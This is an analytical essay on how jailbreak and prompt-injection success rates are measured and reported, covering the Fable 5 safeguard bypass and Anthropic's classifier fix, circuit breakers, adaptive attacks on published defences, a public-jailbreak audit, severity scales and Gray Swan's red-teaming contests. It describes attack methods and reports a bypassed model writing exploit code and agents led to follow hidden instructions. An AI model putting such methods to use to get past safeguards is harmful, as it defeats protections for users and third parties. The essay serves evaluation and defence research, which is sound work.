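According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on both models on June 12, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

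The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure is for one known technique, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop it. It doesn't show that Fable 5 blocks 99% of all jailbreaks, or even 99% of modified versions of this one. The announcement also doesn't give the number of cases tested. To show with 95% confidence that a filter blocks more than 99%, a tester would need about 300 independent cases with no misses, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

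Anthropic does not treat the remaining 1% as successful attacks. It says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This is a judgment about severity, and a tester who counted every unblocked response as a success would score the same cases differently.

Anthropic made a similar argument about the original bypass. In its tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual.

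The comparison is relevant because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that produces what a free model would produce anyway. But it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the same technique might also have worked on harder ones. The announcement also doesn't include how much help the weaker models had, such as whether someone pointed them to the right piece of code. Anthropic had an interest in the bypass turning out to be minor.

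### What Anthropic doesn't expect the filters to stop

Whether the bypass was a failure at all depends partly on what the filters are supposed to block. In July, Anthropic published a list with four categories of cybersecurity request:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The filters should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or breaking into systems. Professionals do this legitimately, but Fable 5 should block it until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking.
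- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The filters let many of these requests through and block a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging. Any block here is a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and benign requests as what it calls a safety margin. If the filter blocks a good deal of harmless material near the boundary, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it will usually reach only that material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and describes the reported bypass as reaching only material within the margin.

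This fits the vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. It fits the exploit demonstration less well because, according to the July list, exploit development is high-risk and Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic could reply that an exploit any model can write isn't dangerous, but the list makes that kind of exception only for finding vulnerabilities.

The categories also matter when measuring Fable 5's jailbreak success rate, because a test made up of low-risk requests would produce a high rate without showing that the filters had failed. The mild requests in older suites had the same problem. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and it expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. As of June 30, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)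 describes an outside test that also found none.

Anthropic also said that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

### A patched attack and its variants

Two years before the Fable 5 episode, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a fix for one attack helps against the next. The paper proposed that even if developers could not build a perfect defence in advance, they could watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appeared.

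Peng and colleagues used six known attacks, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and many-shot jailbreaking, against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A classifier read the input to each model. The defender saw one successful example of each attack. A language model then generated up to 1,000 imitations of that example with different harmful requests, and they trained the classifier on these and on harmless inputs. They adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

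The trained classifier reduced the success rate by 99.6% on new inputs from the same six attacks and by 93.6% on modified versions not used in its training.

Both numbers sound excellent, and they look close together. But 0.4% of the original success rate remained in one case and 6.4% in the other, which is 16 times as much. Suppose an attack worked half the time before the fix:

| | Rate after the fix | Attempts for an even chance of success |
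|---|---|---|
| Same attack | 0.2% | about 350 |
| Modified attack | 3.2% | about 21 |

The last column assumes independent attempts. These figures are reductions in the success rate, so they also measure something different from Anthropic's 99%, which is the share of cases blocked.

The size of the gap depends on the type of fix. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for the filter to block. With one example per attack, this cut the success rate on the original attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the modified attacks than the trained classifier did. A fix that matches an attack's surface text is easy to get around with small changes. For the trained classifier, adding the full set of imitations to the observed examples cut the average success rate across original and modified attacks from about 12% to about 1.3%.

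The test probably understates the gap in practice. All the modified attacks were versions of the six that the classifier had trained on, so none used a new idea, and the people who modified them were not trying to beat this classifier. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers who know how the response system works may design around it.

Anthropic's "over 99%" corresponds to the top row of the table. The announcement gives no figure comparable to the bottom row, such as a success rate for modified versions of Amazon's technique. Anthropic may well have tested such versions, since it worked on the new safeguards with the government for about two weeks.

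Rapid response also works only if the developer notices the attack in time. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful response after sending it. They warn that this is not enough when a single response could do serious damage, and that the method suits attacks that need a long series of answers. Researchers at other companies found the Fable 5 bypass, and it came to light within three days of release, but a criminal who found it first would have had no reason to report it.

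### When a weaker model answers instead

When a filter blocks a request, Fable 5 usually passes the request to a less capable model and notifies the user. After the redeployment, blocked cybersecurity requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August blocked biology requests went to Opus 5.

This makes a success rate harder to define. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful inputs. The filter misses 20 of them and Fable 5 gives harmful help on all 20. The other 980 go to the fallback model, which gives harmful help on 5% of them, or 49. There are at least three ways to score the results:

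- If every block counts as a failed attempt, the success rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
- If the judge scores whatever response comes back, the success rate is 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%.
- If a success has to give the attacker more than the fallback model would, the rate is at most 2%. It is lower if the fallback would have given equally useful help on some of those 20.

The second rule can be written as a formula. With a rate m for the main model behind its filter and a rate f for the fallback,

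success rate = m + (1 − m) × f

which here is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. The gap between the rules grows with more attempts. If every request had these same chances and attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed on 64% of requests under the first rule and 97% under the second.

The first rule suits someone checking the filter, and the second suits someone who wants to know how often the product gives harmful help, whichever model writes it. The third is closest to Anthropic's reasoning about the Amazon report, since it measures what access to Fable 5 adds. Anyone could get the fallback's 49 harmful answers from the older model directly, so they aren't evidence against Fable 5's filters. They are still evidence about the older model, and a developer that reported only the first or third figure would omit them.

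A tester therefore needs to record which model wrote each response. Without that record, a judge can't separate the two sources of success.

The same problem arises for harmless requests. A student whose biology question goes to the fallback still gets an answer, but from a weaker model than the one they chose. This isn't a refusal in the usual sense, so the fallback rates Anthropic reports shouldn't be compared directly with the refusal rates of its earlier filters.

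### The August change to the biology filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It did so because its own assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it didn't want to delay the release until it had a more precise filter.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on August 7, 2026, announced a retrained filter that cut biology-related fallbacks, in which Opus 5 answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for feedback and generated new training data. Questions about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for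 much of their research.

An 85% cut leaves about 15 fallbacks for every 100 before the change. Anthropic didn't publish the number of fallbacks before or after, so it's unclear how common they still are.

Anthropic says it checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It does not report what share of harmful requests the filter catches, or how often jailbreaks succeed against the old or new version.

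If Anthropic had only raised the filter's threshold, it would almost certainly have missed more attacks, for reasons a later section covers. Retraining can reduce both unnecessary fallbacks and missed attacks by making a filter better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones. But Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving too, which leaves a smaller safety margin. By the company's June argument, a jailbreak that gets slightly past a filter with a small margin is more likely to reach something harmful. Without success rates on the same set of attacks before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much protection was lost, if any.

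### Rating severity instead of counting successes

The argument over Amazon's report was about how serious the bypass was, which a success rate couldn't have settled. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, so developers didn't know which reports to handle first and governments didn't know when to act.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The system is based on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale that security teams use for software vulnerabilities.

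Anthropic had published its own draft in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Forum's version may differ from it in detail. Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

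- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

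Under this last rule, a jailbreak's severity rating does not depend on its success rate. A jailbreak that works every time is CJS-0 if it only produces what other tools already provide. The Amazon bypass might well have been CJS-0, if Anthropic's account of it is right. A technique that rarely works can still get a high rating if one of its few successes is dangerous enough.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs a date, since it depends on what other tools attackers have at the time.

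The scale measures a jailbreak's severity by how much an attacker gains over using other available models. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models would be rated less severe, even though attackers as a whole would be better off. Each rating would be correct, but the ratings would not reflect the growing danger.

Success rates can still inform scores in this system. In Anthropic's outline from June, a jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high on ease of weaponization, and one that takes many retries scores low. An ASR@N curve would be good evidence for that score, and the success rate on a varied set of requests could inform the score for breadth. The scale can't replace a test suite, because it rates one technique at a time and doesn't show how often a new attack will get through.

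The scores also depend on who assigns them. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many developers, describes their response to outside reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The developers listen, but they dispute the severity of the findings, decide by themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would give both sides the same terms for that dispute, but wouldn't settle it if the developer still chose which tools to compare against when scoring capability gain.

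## Defences that reported low rates and were then tested by adaptive attackers

Anthropic paid people to attack its filters directly, but researchers who publish a new defence often test it only on existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. The adaptive attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of them. The exceptions were PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel, at just over 80% on a slightly different measure.

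Only two of the retests, on circuit breakers and RPO, involved jailbreaks. The other ten involved prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it for a user follows them. In both, the attacker looks for an input that gets past the model's training or filters, but a success rate for one can't be used as an estimate for the other.

The table gives earlier and later rates for five of the defences, with the attacker's budget in each test:

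| Defence | Earlier test | Rate | Retest | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (Llama 3 8B in the earlier test) | Unaltered requests and nine existing attacks | 3.8% | At least 160 attempts per request | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Fixed attacks from a public benchmark | 2% | Up to 800 queries per task (median 37) | 96% |
| Spotlighting, added to MetaSecAlign | One fixed template | 1% | Up to 800 queries per task (median 37) | 99% |
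| MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro | One fixed template | 0% | Up to 800 queries per task (median 20) | 89% |
| PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro | One fixed template | 0% | Up to 800 queries per task (median 46) | 71% |

The earlier rates for circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign come from their developers. Nasr and colleagues measured the other three, using a template from AgentDojo, a public test of AI agents on tasks such as email and travel booking. The medians cover only the tasks where the search succeeded, so they understate the effort needed on a typical task, especially for PIGuard. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the high rates, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

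Some of the low rates had little to do with the defence. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. The 1% in the table comes from adding Spotlighting to a model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. The template succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks.

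### How developers report a reduction from training

Developers who train a model to resist jailbreaks usually run the same tests before and after training and report the change. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* for a method that works differently from ordinary refusal training.

As a model reads and writes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Zou and colleagues trained models to change these representations when the text was harmful, so that the model would break off or produce gibberish instead of finishing a harmful answer. On harmful examples, training reduces

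max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

where r_old and r_new are the representations from the original model and the new one, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. On harmless examples, training reduces the distance between r_old and r_new, so that the model's ordinary behaviour stays about the same. All the weight is on the first goal at the start of training, and the two have equal weight by the end.

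The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Zou and colleagues describe these as reductions of 90% and 87%, but the remaining rate was more than twice as high on Mistral as on Llama.

An average over several attacks, or over variants of one attack, does not show how often the best one succeeds or how often at least one does. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, ran six automated attacks on a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded on about 2.1% of requests on average. The best attack, PAIR, succeeded on 5.4%, and at least one of the six succeeded on 8.3%.

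It also matters whether the model saw the test attacks during training. For comparison, Zou and colleagues included a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG:

| Attack | Ordinary Mistral | Trained against GCG | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP (transferred) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |

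Training against GCG worked very well on GCG but did little against the other two attacks. The model also differed from ordinary Mistral in the rest of its training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training against GCG. Circuit breakers did slightly worse on GCG but much better on the other attacks, which supports Zou and colleagues' argument that the method can defend against attacks it wasn't trained on. However, they chose their training settings using fixed attack examples from HarmBench's validation set and then tested on HarmBench, so the test wasn't entirely independent of the defence's development.

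A low attack success rate is worth less if the defence makes the model less useful. Circuit breakers barely changed Llama's average score on standard capability tests, which went from 68.8 to 68.3, but they raised false refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 harmless requests from real conversations. The Mistral model trained against GCG refused 10.6% of the same requests, up from 2.0%, and its score on a conversation test also fell more.

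### Later tests of circuit breakers

Several of the nine attacks in the original test require access to the model's internals, which chatbot users don't have. One of these, the input embedding attack, succeeded on 9.6% of requests for Llama and 15.7% for Mistral. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to the same kind of attack, so the earlier rates had depended on a weak version of it.

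Both models in the test were open-weight, so anyone who downloaded them would have the access this attack needs. Zou and colleagues had called that access unrealistically strong, which is a fair point about a model that people can use only through a website.

In August 2024, Li and colleagues tested circuit breakers with attackers who had no such access. Experienced testers used a chat interface and could hold conversations of any length. Up to three people separately tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes per person. They succeeded on 51.7% of requests, compared with 8.3% for the six automated attacks combined. A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average.

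Zou and colleagues had also built a model called Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with related methods. In their own tests, every attack on Cygnet had a success rate of 0% except the input embedding attack, which reached 7.9%. Li and colleagues' human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet had done better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks, but it did worse against the human testers.

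Conversation length probably explains part of the gap. Zou and colleagues had designed and tested circuit breakers for single-turn conversations. Across the four defences that Li and colleagues tested on HarmBench, about 92% of the human successes took more than one turn, and the testers could change approach after each response. Because the automated attacks were limited to one turn, the experiment can't separate the effect of human attackers from that of longer conversations. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison.

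They also didn't run the human test on Llama 3 without a defence, so the 51.7% success rate doesn't show how much protection circuit breakers added. The defence roughly halved the rate if the testers would otherwise have succeeded on nearly every request, but it did almost nothing if they would have succeeded on 55%. The 51.7% does show that a patient person could often get through.

The testers' comments suggest that ordinary users may also have been worse off than the refusal figures imply. One tester reported that the model could turn to gibberish after a harmless question about what doctors do. This is only one person's impression, but an answer that breaks down partway through is arguably more annoying than a polite refusal.

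In the October 2025 retest, an automated attacker that learned from the model's responses reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. Like the human test, the retest did not include an undefended model for comparison. The rate reported for circuit breakers rose from 3.8% to 100% in 16 months without any change to the method.

### Why a fixed suite understates the rate

Let A be the attacks in a fixed suite, and B all the attacks that someone could find with a given budget. If B includes everything in A, any request that falls to an attack in A also falls to one in B, so

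ASR over A ≤ ASR over B

This holds for every defence. The gap is often large because the attacks in A are older than the defence, so its designers could study them, and a method that failed on them would probably never have been published. Later attackers can also study the defence itself.

The gap grows if the designers also tune the defence on the suite. RPO adds a protective instruction to the user's prompt, and its developers optimised the wording against earlier attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against it. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with prompt-based defences like RPO and the kinds that worked on models without them. Researchers had already met this problem in image recognition. Models trained on a fixed collection of attacks failed against new ones, while generating new attacks during training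 made models robust, but only to the kinds of attack used.

The same set of defences can look excellent or mediocre depending on the attack. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences against their 17 attacks. LAA had the highest average success rate without an added defence, at 87%, but a filter called PromptGuard could reduce it to 0%. A developer who tested PromptGuard only on LAA would have concluded that it was perfect. LAA's prompts resemble one another, so a filter can learn to recognise them. PAIR and TAP write more varied prompts, and both still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences in place.

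Adaptive tests have the same limitation to a lesser degree, because no tester finds every attack in B. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios overlapped with their automated tests. The automated search succeeded on 69% of these scenarios. The best participant who tried them all succeeded on 75%, and the participants as a group succeeded on 100%. If the researchers had used only the automated search, nearly a third of the scenarios would have looked secure.

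### An audit with public jailbreaks

A fixed set of attacks can still expose a weak defence if it includes types of attack the designers didn't anticipate. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested six defences that check or alter the user's input. Its 100 jailbreak prompts came mostly from public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and nobody adapted them to the defences. The targets were six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

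The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence and ranged from 10.7% to 16.0% across the five defences tested on single-turn attacks. Nearly all the successes were on two models, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The other four models refused every prompt with no defence.

Most of the defences had been built for attacks like GCG, which add strings of odd-looking text. One of them, perplexity filtering, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The public jailbreaks were fluent English, and the filter flagged nothing in 3,000 checks. Its designers had warned that it would miss prompts written by people. Their original results may well have been accurate for GCG, but they were weak evidence of how the filter would handle a jailbreak copied from Reddit.

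The audit also reports that defences sometimes made models less safe, but the data support this only weakly. The rate was higher with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. One of these defences, Erase-and-Check, only decides whether to block a prompt, so it shouldn't be able to make a model comply more often, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with it. Differences between runs or judge errors probably caused much of that rise, and they could equally explain other changes of similar size.

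The largest increase was from 24% to 38%, on Phi-4 with a defence called SmoothLLM. A gap that large would be unusual on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but one such result among 30 combinations is not surprising. The clearest change in the single-turn tests was an improvement with Self-Denoised Smoothing, which cut Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, far more than chance would normally produce. The defence didn't help Phi-4, so it isn't dependable, but the audit seems too harsh in dismissing the Granite result as noise.

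The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. The audit tested it with attacks spread over four turns, which succeeded in 42.1% of conversations. Again there was no undefended baseline, so we can't tell from this figure whether the monitor helped. It flagged 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the conversations with no successful jailbreak, so its alarms were almost no help in identifying successful jailbreaks. Earlier work had reported a 93% defence success rate for the monitor on a different benchmark. However, the auditors had to choose their own rule for when to raise an alarm, so they may not have reproduced the original monitor exactly.

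### What defenders can say in reply

Defenders can object that adaptive tests give attackers advantages they wouldn't have in practice. This is a good objection to Schwinn's result when the model is closed. It also partly applies to the prompt injection tests. In some of them, the automated attacker could see a filter's confidence score, and the contest participants could watch the agent reason and act. Someone who plants instructions in an email may never see what the agent did with them.

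The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and sees every response. Li and colleagues' testers had only a chat window and half an hour each. Attackers also don't always need to know how the defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full details. The contest participants weren't told about any defences, and they still beat every scenario.

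It is harder to decide how large an attack budget a test should allow. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how difficult that would be. Account bans might stop an attacker long before 800 queries, but most of the successful searches needed fewer than 100.

A second reply is that no single layer has to stop everything. The prompt injection results allow a small check of this. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so combining it with PIGuard gives two layers:

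| System | Search succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with PIGuard | 61% | 45 |
| MetaSecAlign with PIGuard | 64% | 93 |

Adding PIGuard to MetaSecAlign cut the attack success rate by a third. Adding MetaSecAlign's training to a system that already had PIGuard didn't reduce the rate, although successful searches took about twice as many queries. Two layers can therefore be better than one, but multiplying their separate success rates would wrongly assume that they fail independently. The best evidence for layering comes from Anthropic's production filters, in which people free to adapt their attacks found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Those filters were designed to work together, so the result may not apply to a stack of unrelated products.

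The third reply is that a defence can be worthwhile if it only makes attacks more expensive. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro give a rough idea of how much cost each defence adds, and what it does to the agent's ordinary work:

| Defence | Search succeeded | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
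|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

With PIGuard, successful attacks took about 46 queries instead of 13, and 29% of attacks failed within the budget. The extra queries are a minor burden for an automated attacker, and the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting barely affected the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, but it gave almost no protection against attacks.

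The increase can be larger for human attackers. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, so a success took roughly 28 times as many submissions. With PromptGuard, the share was higher than without it on five of six models. These figures are uncertain, because each defence was tested on a single task and the prizes for short prompts encouraged people to keep submitting after they had already succeeded. They suggest that some defences make attacks considerably harder for people and others don't. A buyer can't tell which kind a defence is from a near-zero rate on a fixed suite.

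### What a report of a reduction should state

For a reader to use a claimed reduction, the report needs to include:

- the rates before and after, using the same requests, judge and model settings
- which attacks the developers used for training or tuning, and which were new to the defence
- the number of attempts and turns, the attacker's access, and whether the rate is for an average attack, the best one or any of them
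- whether anyone who understood the defence tried to break it, and how much time or computation they spent
- capability and false refusals, measured on the same version of the system
- which other layers were running during the test

Zou and colleagues' paper on circuit breakers does better on this list than its later reputation might suggest. It gives results for each attack before and after training, reports capability scores and false refusals, and states that the method is for single-turn conversations. But it reports no attack tuned to beat circuit breakers. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected the defence to resist the attacks in the paper, but had little basis for predicting how it would perform against someone trying to get around it.

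## Gray Swan's public contests and break rates per attempt

Another way to test how well models resist attack is to offer the public prize money for breaking them. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run such contests since September 2024 on an online platform called the Arena. In its November 2026 contest, 2.8% of participants' messages produced a break, and 26% of participants managed at least one. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

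These figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on December 1, 2026. The tracker has reports on 78 models, with results from 17 benchmarks and 19 contests. The contests also supply attacks for the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, which avoids one weakness of the older public suites. But attacks replayed from a contest aren't adapted to each new model, so the benchmarks, like other fixed suites, will tend to understate what a new attacker could do.

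### Who attacks, and who decides what counts

Adults in most countries can enter Gray Swan's contests. In 2025, the company's terms barred people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, and its employees could not win prizes.

Participants don't need a technical background. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking AI agents takes much more expertise than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena still has about 15,000 community members, and the company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates.

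Gray Swan hides the models' names during a contest, and its 2025 leaderboard still lists some under labels such as "Model Spica". Hiding the names stops participants from choosing targets by reputation and makes it harder to start with an attack already known to work on a particular model. They can still learn by trial and error which labels are easy to break. Every model on the public Arena has its guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without guardrails, and participants in those contests sign nondisclosure agreements.

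In the November contest, an attempt was one message from a participant. A break is an attempt that the judges accept as successful. Since Gray Swan's contests cover both jailbreaks and prompt injection, a break may be a model giving a harmful answer or an agent following hidden instructions. In the 2025 contest on AI agents, automated judges and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, decided which attempts counted as breaks.

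Participants in a prize contest earn money for responses that the judge accepts, so they have a reason to look for the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. The judge's mistakes would distort the lowest break rates most. If the judge wrongly accepted one failed message in 1,000, those errors would account for about a third of a 0.3% break rate but less than a hundredth of an 11.4% rate.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has a written conflict-of-interest policy but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection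 AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a prompt injection contest that began in October 2026.

Gray Swan ranks companies that are also its customers or sponsors. One small sign of its independence is that an Nvidia model came last in the November contest, even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks.

### Several rates from one contest

The November contest ran from the 16th to the 27th. Its results give at least five different rates:

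| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often did a message produce a break? | 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages | 2.8% |
| What share of participants broke anything? | 1,179 of 4,508 people | 26% |
| How often did a message break the hardest model? | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% |
| How often did a message break the easiest model? | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 11.4% |
| What share of the ranked models did someone break? | 24 of 24 models | 100% |

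The last rate follows from the third, because even the hardest model to break had a rate above zero. An earlier contest on prompt injection had the same result. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and had broken every model.

Gray Swan prints the totals directly below the November contest without labeling them, but they almost certainly belong to that contest. They can't cover all 19 contests, which had 8.5 million conversations between them, because every conversation contains at least one message and the message total is below 8.5 million. It is unclear which models the totals cover, because they count 26 tested models and the contest ranks 24. Gray Swan may have left two models out of the ranking because they received too few messages, or withdrawn them partway through, but the tracker includes no explanation.

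### How the attackers affect each rate

In November, 74% of participants finished without achieving a break, although the average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If everyone had sent that many, and each message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have achieved at least one.

Most of the people who had no breaks may have given up early. At a break rate of 2.8% per message, someone who stops after 25 messages has about an even chance of having none. Many were probably also much less skilled than the leaders. The 1,179 people who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that they reused attacks that worked many times. The totals aren't enough to separate the effect of skill from that of persistence.

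The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a determined person is to succeed. It is the share of entrants who broke at least one model, and entrants include anyone who tried for a few minutes and left. Adding one very weak model could raise the figure even if the others stayed the same, and attracting more beginners would probably lower it.

The 2.8% also depends on which models people chose to attack, since it is an average of the rates for individual models, weighted by the messages each one received. Suppose a contest had only two models, with the rates of GPT-6.1 Terra and Nemotron. If participants sent 90% of their messages to GPT-6.1 Terra, the overall rate would be

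0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 11.4% ≈ 1.4%

If 90% of the messages went to Nemotron instead, the overall rate would be 10.3%. A developer can't use the overall rate to judge whether its own model is safer than average unless it knows how the messages were divided among the models.

Per-model rates avoid this problem, so they are the best of these figures for comparing models. On average, a break took about 330 messages on GPT-6.1 Terra and nine on Nemotron. But the two models may not have faced equally skilled attackers. Suppose experts succeed against a model with 1% of their messages and beginners with 0.1%. The model's break rate is 0.55% if experts send half the messages and 0.19% if they send a tenth. If the best participants spent most of their time on the hardest models, those models would look weaker relative to the others than they really are.

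Counting messages also makes attacks that build up over several messages look less successful. If a participant gets a break on the tenth message of a conversation, the rate is 10% per message but 100% per conversation. If another participant sends one message in each of ten conversations and succeeds once, both rates are 10%. Measuring how often long conversations end in a break requires the per-conversation rate.

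The rates are also less precise than they look. With hundreds of thousands of messages per model, sampling error would be tiny if the messages were independent, but they came in clusters from a limited number of people. One participant with a good attack could send it hundreds of times and noticeably raise one model's rate. The number of people who attacked each model is a better guide to the precision of its rate than the number of messages.

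None of these rates is an ASR@N. To calculate one, a researcher would have to group the messages by request and by model. With thousands of people trying, the result might well be close to 100% for many models, as it was in Anthropic's first public test.

### The 2025 contest on AI agents

Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make agents carry out 44 specific harmful behaviours and won $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a break rate of 3.4% per attempt.

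The rate in November 2026 was a little lower, at 2.8%, but it was calculated per message, whereas Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* for the 2025 contest gives breaks per chat. The first ten models on the 2025 leaderboard account for about 930,000 chats, so the 1.8 million attempts were probably chats too. If those chats averaged two messages each, the 2025 rate would be 1.7% per message, which is lower than the 2026 rate.

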